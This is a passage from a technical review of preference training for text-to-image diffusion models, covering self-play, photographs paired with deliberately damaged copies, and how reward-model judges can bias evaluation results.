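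Without a run that restores the sigmoid or uses old samples, it is unclear whether either change helps. The pushing part may do little, judging by the published algorithm, which samples from a copy of the policy and updates this copy after every training step. The copy and the policy then make the same noise prediction whenever training computes a gradient, so the pushing part has zero gradient, as at the start of a SPIN-Diffusion round. Only the SFT gradient on the trusted images remains, and the fresh samples affect only when the threshold switches it off. The code may differ, for example by sampling with smoothed weights, but if it doesn't, Diffusion-DRO is closer to SFT with a stopping rule than to DPO.

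Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that simple prompts are more likely to reach the top 500 because they tend to produce better images. As a result, the trained model may do well only on a limited range of subjects.

### Does the model learn quality or the source?

In all these pairs, the source of an image determines its label, so the model can lower the loss by learning any difference between the two sources. Trusted images may show better hands, but they may also be sharper, more saturated or in the style of a particular generator. The loss doesn't separate the differences people care about from the rest.

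The best solution for a single round makes this more precise. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, study a closely related loss that judges each image separately instead of in pairs. They prove that, with enough capacity and a suitable balance between the trusted and generated images, the best model is

$$p_{k+1} \;\propto\; p_{\text{trusted}}^{\,1/\beta}\; p_k^{\,1-1/\beta}$$

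The SPIN-Diffusion loss has the same solution, because the best margin for a pair is the difference in $\log(p_{\text{trusted}}/p_k)$ between its two images. The model therefore learns how much more common an image is in the trusted collection than in its own output.

Suppose 70% of the trusted images have vivid colours and 50% of the model's do. With $\beta = 1$, the best model makes vivid images 70% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it makes them 84% of the time, which exaggerates the difference. The same exaggeration would raise the share of images with well-drawn hands from 50% to 84% if 70% of the trusted images had them, so it helps with some traits and harms others.

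Zheng and colleagues have a good reply to the objection. They argue that telling the sources apart is the whole aim, and compare their method with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that learns from a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. If the trusted images are sharper than the model's, its lack of sharpness is an error too, and training should remove every such difference until the sources can't be told apart.

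Their experiments support this when the aim is to reproduce a dataset. They used models that generate images from a category instead of a text prompt and measured FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Self-play lowered FID from 1.60 to 0.97 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and from 1.96 to 1.26 at 512 × 512. In a test on a smaller dataset, more ordinary training didn't help.

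New rounds can also correct an exaggeration. If the model's images have become more vivid than the collection's, the next round makes them less vivid. But repeated rounds may not converge. If every round reached its best solution, the model's distance from the collection, measured in log-odds, would be multiplied by $1-1/\beta$ each time. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the share of vivid images would alternate between 84% and 50% forever, and with a smaller $\beta$ the swings would grow. Zheng and colleagues typically use values from 0.01 to 0.1. They don't train each round to its end, and they keep the best version, so their results depend on stopping early.

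The method can aim only to match the collection of trusted images. That is the goal for ImageNet, but a set of preferred images is only a substitute for what people want. If a tenth of the trusted images show the wrong number of dogs, a model that matches them perfectly will make that mistake a tenth of the time. A team can raise this limit by choosing better images, as Wu and colleagues did. Yuan and colleagues don't report the scores of their trusted images, so it is unclear how close SD1.5 came to the limit.

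### When the sources are too far apart

Pick-a-Pic's images come from generators related to SD1.5. Na, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Boost Your Human Image Generation Model via Direct Preference Optimization*, tried a much wider gap, with photographs of people as the preferred images. Their starting model had already gone through SFT on these photographs. They then trained it with Diffusion-DPO to prefer each photograph to the model's own image for the same caption. This made the model far worse, so they divided training into three stages:

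- **Easy:** the best of the model's own images against the worst, as ranked by PickScore.
- **Normal:** photographs that the starting model has partly noised and rebuilt, against the preferred images from the easy stage.
- **Hard:** photographs rebuilt from so little noise that they look almost unchanged, against the preferred images from the normal stage.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | FID | Sharpness |
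|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on photographs (starting model) | 21.74 | −0.07 | 37 | 19 |
| Photographs against own images, one stage | 17.93 | −1.89 | 113 | 36 |
| Easy stage | 22.54 | 0.71 | 36 | 20 |
| Easy and normal stages | 22.54 | 0.65 | 26 | 25 |
| All three stages | 22.47 | 0.58 | 29 | 30 |
| Normal and hard stages only | 19.84 | −0.83 | 72 | 20 |
| All three datasets mixed together | 21.32 | −0.05 | 57 | 9 |

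One-stage training used only real photographs as the preferred images, yet it tripled the distance between the model's images and real photographs. The sharpness score, which measures fine pixel contrast, nearly doubled. That increase is consistent with the model exaggerating a superficial difference between real and generated images, although severe artifacts can also raise the score. Na and colleagues suggest that the gap between real and generated images was probably too large. Two other preference losses also made the model worse on the same pairs, so the sigmoid isn't the only cause.

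The staged results suggest that trusted images work better when the two sources are more alike. In the hard stage, both images come from the same photograph, so they share pose and composition and differ mainly in fine detail. Na and colleagues also got better results with lightly rebuilt photographs than with untouched ones. Rebuilding may remove traces that would identify a photograph, but they didn't test this explanation.

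The rejected images were still useful. After the normal stage, SFT on the hard-stage photographs alone gave a PickScore of 21.91 and an FID of 35, while DPO on the pairs improved both, with a PickScore of 22.47 and an FID of 29.

A more direct test of source detection would check how often the trained policy's implicit reward agrees with human labels on pairs in which both images come from the same generator. A policy that had learned only to recognise the source would agree no more often than chance. Yuan, Wu, Na and their colleagues don't report such a test.

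### When the model's own image is good

Self-play also assumes that the model's own image is always worse than the trusted one. This becomes less true as the model improves, and some rejected images may be better than the trusted images they are paired with. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this by checking the label during training. Its method, SePPO, generates the second image with a randomly chosen earlier version of the policy. If that version denoises the trusted image better than the current policy does, SePPO treats that version's image as more likely to be good and no longer pushes the policy away from it. The check is based on the model that made the image, so it can still be wrong about the image itself.

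Other teams inspect the generated images to choose which to reject. *DesignDiffusion* (2025) trains a generator for designs that contain text, using original designs as the preferred images. The model generates several images for each prompt, a multimodal model reads the words in them, and the one with the worst lettering becomes the rejected image. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, when a reference image exists, annotators compare the model's images with it and mark the worst as rejected if it differs significantly from the reference.

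Using the worst of several generated images as the rejected example makes the label more reliable and gives the model a useful difference to learn, such as correct spelling. But the preferred and rejected images come from different sources, so the model can also lower its loss by copying superficial traits of the trusted image. The same applies to video in *RealDPO* (2025), which uses real clips as the preferred examples and also updates the reference model during training.

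## Real photographs and deliberately damaged copies

In self-play, the preferred and rejected images come from different sources, so a model can lower its loss just by recognising the source. Damaging part of a good image and using the damaged copy as the rejected one removes most of that difference. The two images share their subject and layout, and no person or reward model has to choose between them.

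### RealAlign

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, use professional photographs as the preferred images. They object that even the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic often have visible defects or unnatural colours. A label then shows which of two flawed pictures is better, but not what a good picture looks like. Their method, RealAlign, starts with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and builds pairs in four steps:

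1. A filter keeps the 10,475 photographs with above-average colourfulness.
2. One network finds the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an inpainting version of SD1.5 repaints it from the caption. This model is fairly weak, so the new region often looks worse or fits the caption less well.
3. PickScore scores both images, and the pipeline drops pairs with a gap below 0.02, leaving 4,041.
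4. PickScore ranks the remaining photographs, and the top 512 pairs become the training set.

Training has two stages. The first uses the loss from Diffusion-DRO to move the policy toward the photographs. The second is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the 512 pairs. On SD1.5, this stage runs for 1,000 steps of 256 pairs each, so each pair is used about 500 times.

The next table compares RealAlign with Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. The SD1.5 scores are for the Pick-a-Pic test prompts and the SD3.5-Medium scores for DrawBench. DeQA is a network that rates technical image quality.

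| Model and training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, no training | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| SD1.5, RealAlign | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| SD3.5-Medium, no training | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 | 5.44 |
| SD3.5-Medium, Diffusion-DPO | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 | 5.44 |
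| SD3.5-Medium, RealAlign | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 | 5.55 |

RealAlign matches or slightly exceeds Diffusion-DPO on all of these measures. On a sixth, UnifiedReward, Diffusion-DPO leads by 0.01 on SD3.5-Medium.

The SD3.5-Medium results also show that training on Pick-a-Pic can still raise a newer model's preference scores from reward models. But it lowers the model's DeQA score, which measures technical image quality, while RealAlign improves both.

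On SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO is a fairly weak baseline. Poly-DPO reached an ImageReward score of 0.68 on the same test prompts using the same human pairs, compared with 0.38 for RealAlign. These results come from two different papers, but the papers' scores for Diffusion-DPO are close (0.30 and 0.33), so the comparison is reasonable.

Eighteen people also compared SD3.5-Medium images for 60 prompts, and the majority vote decided each prompt. RealAlign won 38, tied 10 and lost 12 against the original model, and won 34, tied 6 and lost 20 against Diffusion-DPO. Its lead over the original model is clear. Its lead over Diffusion-DPO is less certain, because two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 in about one in 13 studies.

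RealAlign beat the original model on 11 of 15 anime prompts, 11 of 15 concept-art prompts, and 16 of the 30 prompts for paintings and photographs. The number of prompts is small, but training on photographs doesn't seem to have limited the model to photographic styles.

### What the photographs contribute

Chen and colleagues also trained SD1.5 with each stage alone:

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
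|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| Pairs alone | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| First stage alone | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 | 5.57 |
| Both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |

Training on the pairs alone produces most of the gain in technical quality but has little effect on PickScore, while the first stage improves PickScore and HPSv3 more. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result from the pairs alone to the distribution shift between photographs and the model's own images. Their ablations don't include SFT on the same photographs, so they don't show whether the first stage needs its special loss.

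Damaging only part of the photograph matters less than one might expect. When SD1.5 generated a completely new rejected image from each caption, PickScore was 21.05 and DeQA rose to 4.00, though HPSv3 fell to 7.09. Na and colleagues also trained a model to prefer photographs to generated images, and it became far worse. It is unclear why RealAlign avoided this, since Na and colleagues' model had also trained on photographs beforehand.

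Experiments that replaced the photographs with AI-generated images pose a more serious problem for the case for real data. Chen and colleagues ran the same two stages with preferred images from Pick-a-Pic v2 and with popular images from Civitai, a site where people share AI-generated pictures.

| Preferred images | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
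| Photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
| Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

The model trained on Civitai images scores higher than the model trained on photographs on every measure. PickScore and ImageReward may undervalue photographic qualities because they were trained on generated images, but HPSv3, whose training data included photographs, also gives the Civitai-trained model a higher score. People might still prefer the model trained on photographs, but the user study didn't compare the two.

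Photographs have better technical quality than Pick-a-Pic's images, but overall these results support using carefully chosen good images, whether or not they are real.

The comparison between 512 and 851,000 pairs also understates RealAlign's use of human labels, because the 512 pairs were selected with PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices. Without filtering, RealAlign reached a PickScore of 20.88 and an ImageReward score of 0.22 on SD1.5, both below Diffusion-DPO's. Selecting the top 512 pairs by PickScore raised these to 21.05 and 0.32. About two-fifths of RealAlign's total gain in PickScore therefore depends on using PickScore to choose the photographs. RealAlign's HPSv3 and DeQA scores were above Diffusion-DPO's even without filtering, so the selection doesn't explain all of its success.

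### Four ways to build pairs for human anatomy

In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare photographs with generated images, using the same number of pairs for each. They aim to reduce errors such as extra fingers and distorted faces.

To make their own pairs, the team first uses FLUX to generate images of people in body poses taken from existing pictures. Annotators remove the images with implausible anatomy. To damage a good image, the team either uses an inpainting model to redraw a region with an anatomical error, or alters the pose skeleton and regenerates the image. Eleven annotators then check that the error is clear and that the rest of the image has hardly changed.

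The comparison includes three other kinds of pair. The first consists of two independently generated images ranked by a reward model, and the second of the best and worst images from a larger group. The third consists of a photograph and a copy damaged in the same way as the FLUX images. Training uses the same prompts and plain DPO for all four sets. The table gives the share of images in which Gemini-3-Pro, a vision-language model, found an obvious anatomical error, across 500 test prompts.

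| Training pairs | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 87.3% |
| Two generated images, ranked | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Best and worst of a larger group | 37.1% | 80.4% |
| Photograph and damaged copy | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Generated image and damaged copy | 29.3% | 77.5% |

Damaged copies work better than ranked images for both models. One possible reason is that ranked images differ in many ways besides anatomy. Another is that reward models often fail to detect damaged bodies, so their labels may be poor.

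Generated images work better than photographs, by 6.3 points on FLUX but only 0.8 on SDXL. One would expect this from distribution shift, because FLUX made the generated images, so they are closer to its output than to SDXL's. The human checks may also have helped, since the paper describes them for the generated images but not for the photographs.

SFT on only the good generated images reduced the error rate to 39.1% on FLUX and 82.0% on SDXL. The damaged copies therefore account for most of DPO's gain on FLUX and almost half of it on SDXL.

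Plain DPO on these pairs also lowered FLUX's HPSv3 score from 10.31 to 9.68. Li, Shi and colleagues write that plain DPO consistently reduces overall quality, but all five of SDXL's quality scores ended slightly above the original model's and below those of SFT.

To protect quality on FLUX, the team changed the loss in two ways. Denoising errors inside the damaged region count eleven times as much as errors elsewhere, and the loss targets a fixed margin instead of always rewarding a wider one. Together, these changes gave an error rate of 28.9% and an HPSv3 score of 10.36. The fixed margin alone restored quality but left the error rate at 33.7%. Human raters also found fewer errors with the full method, 26.8% instead of 45.2% on FLUX and 85.7% instead of 97.5% on SDXL.

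### Text in images

Constructed pairs suit written words because the designer knows which letters should appear. In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) prompt Google's Imagen 3 for a single picture with two panels that have the same background. The left panel should contain a word and the right a misspelling of it, such as "TASTE" and "TASTN". They cut the picture in half to get the pair, then use Gemini 2.5 to check that the backgrounds match and the words differ.

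Diffusion-DPO adds the same noise to both images, so the network receives identical input wherever the backgrounds match. The gradients from those areas nearly cancel, leaving mainly the difference between the letters. They don't cancel exactly, because the network's prediction for one area also depends on the rest of the image.

DPO on only 300 pairs lowered SDXL's word error rate from 72.2% to 64.6% on 2,000 test prompts, though the trained model still gets most words wrong. SFT on the correct panels left the error rate at 72.1%, so imitating Imagen doesn't explain the gain. DPO on pairs with different backgrounds raised it to 74.5%, which supports the idea that matching backgrounds help.

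Constructing pairs this way also doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. The prompt Reddy and colleagues publish for checking pairs with Gemini doesn't include the intended word, so a pair could pass even if its preferred image contains a spelling mistake. Character-recognition software could catch such mistakes by comparing the text in the image with the intended word.

Such software can also measure the results of training, as in *TextAlign* (2026), which trains with DPO using a reward for text rendering. Text accuracy improved for both FLUX and Z-Image, another generator, but FLUX's PickScore fell.

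Recognition software is less reliable for complex characters. *GlyphPrinter* (Shuai, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that recognition models can identify a character correctly despite missing or extra strokes, so their output may make a malformed character look correct. The team instead had people mark the correct and incorrect regions in 7,117 images from the model they wanted to improve.

A label for a whole image can also be misleading. Suppose the prompt asks for "12345", and one image gets only "123" right while the other gets only "45" right. If the first image wins because it has more correct digits, DPO also trains the model toward that image's wrong last two digits and away from the other image's correct ones. Shuai and colleagues therefore compare regions instead of whole images, either the same region in two images or good and bad regions in one image.

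On complex characters, this raised the share of completely correct texts from 69.8% to 80.2%, compared with 75.5% for SFT on the correct regions alone. These results were scored by a vision-language model, which can miss fine errors. With extra guidance during generation, human ratings of character accuracy also rose, from 7.5 to 8.3 out of 10.

### Damaging the prompt

The rejected image can come from a worse prompt, as in ViPO's pairs for prompt-following. In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) randomly delete 40% to 70% of the word pieces in each of 200,000 prompts. The original model then generates one image from the full prompt and one from the damaged prompt.

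Their method, DDSPO, also changes what the policy learns to predict. Diffusion-DPO uses the noise added to an image as the target. DDSPO uses predictions from a better and a worse version of the policy. If human-labelled pairs are available, SFT on the preferred images produces the better version and SFT on the rejected images the worse one. Without human labels, the reference model plays both roles by receiving the full prompt $c$ or the damaged prompt $c^-$. The two relative errors are then

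$$\Delta_w = \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2$$

$$\Delta_l = \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,t,c^-)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,t,c^-)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2$$

They replace $\Delta(x^w)$ and $\Delta(x^l)$ in the Diffusion-DPO loss.

The term $\Delta_w$ keeps the policy close to the reference model and has no gradient at the start. The initial change therefore comes from $\Delta_l$, which moves the policy's prediction away from the one for the damaged prompt. Classifier-free guidance similarly moves the prediction away from one made without the prompt, so DDSPO may partly build stronger guidance into the network.

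Kim and colleagues trained SD1.4 with Diffusion-DPO and DDSPO on the same constructed pairs. Lower FID scores are better.

| Training of SD1.4 | GenEval | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 13.1 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 48.4% | 18.0 |
| DDSPO | 50.5% | 16.4 |

Most of the gain on GenEval comes from the pairs, since ordinary Diffusion-DPO trained on them achieves three-quarters of it. Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 raised the score of the closely related SD1.5 by only 0.7 points. Pairs built to teach prompt-following seem to do so much better than general human preferences. FID gets worse with both methods, though Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between the training prompts and the test captions.

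The type of damage affects what improves. Randomly deleting words from the prompts gave the best GenEval score, 50.5%, and an HPSv2 score of 27.28. When a language model instead rewrote them to make the images less attractive, GenEval was 47.6% and HPSv2 was 27.51.

Human-labelled pairs can still improve results. DDSPO raised SDXL's HPSv2 score from 27.89 to 28.78 without human labels, and to 29.09 with Pick-a-Pic's human-labelled pairs. Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic reached 28.55.

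### Safe and unsafe versions of a scene

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also known as SafetyDPO, builds pairs to prevent harmful images. A language model writes an unsafe prompt, then rewrites it to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. The image generator makes a picture from each prompt. The safe picture is always preferred, even for the unsafe prompt, so training deliberately teaches the model not to follow part of that prompt. To limit the effect on harmless requests, the method also trains on the same pair with the safe prompt.

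The dataset has 23,690 pairs covering 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. About two-thirds of the pairs are for training. The method trains a small set of added weights for each category and then merges the sets.

On the test prompts, automatic detectors flagged 51% of SD1.5's images as unsafe before training and 7% afterwards. On a separate set of unsafe prompts written by people, the rate fell from 36% to 11%. Images generated from harmless captions matched those captions slightly less well after training.

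Liu, Chen and colleagues also tried other preferred images for the unsafe prompts. Using a plain black image left 21% of outputs unsafe and made images for harmless captions clearly worse. Putting a warning sign over the unsafe image left 16% unsafe. The paired safe image probably works better because it shows the model what to draw instead.

However, an unsafe prompt doesn't always produce an unsafe image. The detectors flagged only about half of the original model's images for such prompts. They may have missed some harmful images, but other unflagged images were probably harmless, and training would still use them as rejected images.

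### Faults the designer didn't think of

A constructed pair can have a clean label and differ by a single fault, but only if the damage works as intended. In the anatomy study, annotators kept 43% of about 25,000 candidate pairs. RealAlign removed 61% of its pairs for falling below a minimum gap, though it measured that gap with a reward model instead of human annotators.

The larger limitation is that the pairs cover only faults the designer thought of. Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their damaged images don't include every kind of anatomical error. Their trained models can also draw a realistic hand that shows the wrong number of fingers for the prompt. The misspellings in *Di3PO* are similarly limited because they must resemble mistakes the model makes. SDXL tends to repeat or omit letters, but another generator might need different examples.

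Keeping everything else the same has drawbacks too. If two images have the same composition, the model can't learn from them which composition is better. Such a pair also does little to stop the policy from getting worse in ways that neither image shows. This may be why FLUX's general quality scores fell in both the anatomy study and *TextAlign*.

Using the model's own mistakes, as Shuai and colleagues do, makes the designer less likely to overlook a common form of a fault, but people then have to find and mark the mistakes. A team can train on general preference pairs first and then on constructed pairs. When Chen and colleagues applied RealAlign to models already trained with Diffusion-DPO or Flow-GRPO, all the reported scores improved further.

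## How evaluation can favour one source of pairs

Chen and colleagues used PickScore to choose RealAlign's 512 pairs and again to score the trained model. This kind of overlap is common because researchers use the same few reward models to make pairs and to test the results. These models also disagree with people quite often, and each team tests a little differently.

### When the labeller is also the judge

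A policy trained on a reward model's labels also learns that model's biases, such as giving higher scores to vivid colours. If the same reward model is then used for evaluation, the extra vividness raises the policy's score. A policy trained on other labels doesn't benefit from this bias, so it can score lower even if people like its images just as much.

The problem can also occur with human labels. PickScore was trained on choices made by Pick-a-Pic's users, so it may favour a policy trained on those users' pairs. The table marks this kind of overlap as indirect.

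| Study | Images in the pairs | What labelled or selected them | Judges of the results | Overlap | Did people compare the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Pic, Karthik and colleagues | Four generators | HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, ImageReward, VQAScore | VQAScore, DSG, a visual-quality model, GenEval | VQAScore | Yes, on 450 prompts |
| *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues | Newer generators | Mostly vision-language models | Benchmarks, GPT-4o, reward models | Vision-language models in both roles | People checked the labels |
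| *DeDPO* | Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 | People, Qwen2.5-VL, FiFA's filter | PickScore, HPSv2, Gemini | PickScore, through the filter | No |
| Online DPO, Hu and colleagues | The policy's own | PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, ImageReward, aesthetic predictor | The same five | All five | Not in the main results |
| SAIL, He and colleagues | Pick-a-Pic and the policy's own | People, then the policy | PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, aesthetic predictor | PickScore, indirectly | Not in the main results |
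| SPIN-Diffusion, Yuan, Chen and colleagues | Pick-a-Pic's preferred images and the policy's own | People chose the trusted images | PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, aesthetic predictor | PickScore, indirectly | Not in the main results |
| RealAlign, Chen and colleagues | Photographs and damaged copies | The construction, then PickScore | PickScore, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, HPSv3, DeQA, aesthetic predictor | PickScore | Yes, on 60 prompts |

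RealAlign has a second, less obvious overlap, because its photographs come from HPDv3, the dataset Ma and colleagues used to train HPSv3. On SD3.5-Medium, RealAlign raised the HPSv3 score 3.6 times as much as Diffusion-DPO did, but the PickScore only 1.4 times as much. HPSv3 may be a better measure of photographic quality, but its training data may also have included some of the same photographs.

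The inpainting study by Yuan, Shen and colleagues tests circularity more directly, because all nine reward models that supplied labels also scored every result. GPT-4 served as a separate judge. These are the BrushNet scores for two of the labellers:

| Source of the labels | PickScore | HPSv2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 22.13 | 27.51 | 79.4 |
| PickScore | 22.25 | 27.32 | 82.7 |
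| HPSv2 | 22.14 | 27.82 | 79.9 |

Each reward model gives the higher score to the policy trained on its own labels. HPSv2 scores the PickScore-trained policy below the untrained model, although GPT-4 rates that policy clearly the best of the three. Evaluating with HPSv2 alone would therefore have led to a conclusion that contradicts GPT-4's ratings.

Reward models don't always give their highest score to the policy trained on their own labels. On BrushNet, four of the nine did, when about one would be expected by chance. On FLUX.1 Fill, only HPSv2 did, and most of the other reward models also ranked the HPSv2-trained policy first. According to the conference version of the study, training on CLIP's or VQAScore's labels could even lower the policy's score from that same model.

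The choice of judge can also decide which source of pairs seems better. Hu and colleagues compared the public SPIN-Diffusion model and their own online DPO model with the original SD1.5. SPIN-Diffusion had the higher win rate according to PickScore (81% against 77%) and the aesthetic predictor (85% against 73%), while online DPO had the higher win rate according to HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP. Online DPO's average win rate across the five judges was three points higher, but all five had been used to label its training pairs and none had been used to label pairs for SPIN-Diffusion.

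SPIN-Diffusion won only 45% of comparisons scored by CLIP on the Pick-a-Pic prompts and 39% on PartiPrompts, so by that measure self-play made images match their prompts less well. The original evaluation didn't use CLIP as a judge, and all four scores it did use rose.

### What a win rate can mean

Yuan, Chen and colleagues checked how often their four judges agreed with people, using Pick-a-Pic training pairs for 500 prompts. PickScore gave the human-preferred image the higher score in 74.07% of pairs, ImageReward in 62.00%, HPSv2 in 61.54% and the aesthetic predictor in 51.89%. Random guessing would give 50%. PickScore was probably trained on some of these pairs, so its figure may be too high. No judge could reach 100%, since some labels reflect careless clicks or unusual tastes.

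If a judge disagrees with people on 26% of pairs, its win rates can be off by up to 26 percentage points when all the disagreements favour the same model. For example, if people prefer each of two models on half the pairs, one model's win rate under this judge could be 76%.

The next table applies this limit to SPIN-Diffusion's win rates over the team's own Diffusion-DPO model.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Reported win rate | Possible win rate among people |
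|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 74.1% | 62.4% | 36% to 88% |
| ImageReward | 62.0% | 55.8% | 18% to 94% |
| HPSv2 | 61.5% | 56.2% | 18% to 95% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 51.9% | 86.8% | 39% to 100% |

Every range includes 50%, so none of these results alone shows that people prefer the self-play images. The PickScore win rate over the original SD1.5 is more convincing. Even with the lower of the two published figures, 79.8%, people would prefer the self-play images in about 54% of comparisons in the worst case. These limits assume that the judges agree with people as often on the new images as on Pick-a-Pic's. The judges may agree with people more often when one image is much worse than the other.

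If a judge's errors were random, they would pull every win rate toward 50%. No win rate could then exceed 74% with PickScore as the judge, or 52% with the aesthetic predictor. The 86.8% in the table is far above the aesthetic predictor's limit. Either the predictor is much more accurate on these images, or it gives higher scores for something that self-play reliably changes and that hardly influenced people's choices in Pick-a-Pic. More test prompts wouldn't settle which is true, because they reduce chance variation but not consistent bias.

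Averaging the scores can make this worse. SPIN-Diffusion's overall score is the plain average of four scores on very different scales. About 65% of its lead over the team's own Diffusion-DPO model comes from the aesthetic score, the least reliable of the four, and about 0.1% comes from HPSv2, whose scores barely vary.

### Biases that people share

Recent studies have identified some features that skew these judges' scores. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time. Of 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). Its correlation with ImageReward scores was only 0.30.

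In one example, SD1.5 was prompted for an attractive face and GPT-Image-2, a much newer generator, for an unattractive one with the same structure. Four reward models preferred the SD1.5 face, despite its visible defects. The PickScore gap was 0.49, slightly more than SD1.5 usually gains from Diffusion-DPO. Pairs that only taught a model to draw more attractive people could therefore produce a respectable improvement in its reward-model scores on portrait prompts.

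Human raters have the same bias. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces, telling them all the images were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image. In a leaderboard simulated from these choices, attractive generated faces scored 124 points higher than less attractive real ones, which means winning about two comparisons in three. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings. Still, the result suggests a human study can favour one source of pairs for reasons unrelated to image quality.

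Using a vision-language model instead can bias the evaluation. According to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), such models match people fairly well on overall ratings but are far worse than people at detecting incorrect anatomy. Hong and colleagues found that reward models also often miss damaged bodies and objects. An evaluation that relied on both kinds of model could therefore miss much of the benefit of the anatomy pairs in the previous section.

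A judge can also become less reliable as training goes on. In a reinforcement learning run described in *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising even as the images became severely oversaturated around step 160. A judge that is accurate on ordinary images may therefore be inaccurate on images from a policy trained to raise its score.

### Best-of-five scoring and different baselines

Yuan, Chen and colleagues generated five images for each prompt and reported the four judging scores of only the image with the highest average. This raises the results of every model, including the original SD1.5, whose ImageReward score was 0.82, compared with 0.16 or less in several other papers on similar prompts.

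Scoring each model by the best of five images can also change the order of the models. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five images is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A model with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would score 1.16, while one with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 0.88. The first model would rank higher, even though the second gives better results on average to someone who generates one image.

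With enough images to choose from, selecting the best one raises the score more than preference training does. In *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (2024), plain SDXL had a PickScore of 22.2 and its Diffusion-DPO version had 22.6. Choosing the best of 1,440 images by PickScore raised these to 24.3 and 24.6. Selection added about five times as much as preference training, and the gap between the two models shrank slightly.

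Scores for the same model also differ between papers that don't select the best image. The table compares SD1.5 before and after Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Evaluation | PickScore: SD1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | Gain | ImageReward: SD1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 20.62 | 21.07 | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.65 | 21.03 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
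| Yuan, Chen and colleagues, best of five | 21.20 | 21.59 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.15 |

The original SD1.5 in the best-of-five test has a higher PickScore than the Diffusion-DPO models in the other two tests. Even between those two, the original models' ImageReward scores differ by 0.17, as much as Chen and colleagues found Diffusion-DPO to add. Differences in prompts, samplers, numbers of denoising steps or scoring code could all contribute to these gaps. Gains over the original model vary much less across papers than the scores do, so they are better to compare.

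Measured gains still depend on which version of a method serves as the baseline. SPIN-Diffusion's final PickScore is 22.00, compared with 21.59 for the released Diffusion-DPO model and 21.89 for the version the SPIN-Diffusion team trained itself. Reporting only the comparison with the released model would make self-play's advantage look more than three times as large.

Teams can even disagree about whether a method helps. Li, Xu and colleagues found that SFT on Pick-a-Pic lowered SDXL's PickScore, apparently because the images were too low in quality for training SDXL. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), the SFT version of SDXL scored higher than the original, at 22.24 against 22.03. Different training settings could explain the conflicting results, so image quality may not be the only reason for the drop.

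### Designing a fair comparison

A common comparison sets human-labelled Pick-a-Pic images against fresh images labelled by reward models, which changes two things at once. Four training sets would separate them:

- Pick-a-Pic images with their human labels
- the same images with labels from a reward model
- fresh images from the policy, with labels from that reward model
- the same fresh images with human labels

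Comparing the first two sets shows the effect of the labels on old images, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of the images. The fourth set is the most expensive, but it shows whether the better choice of labels depends on the images.

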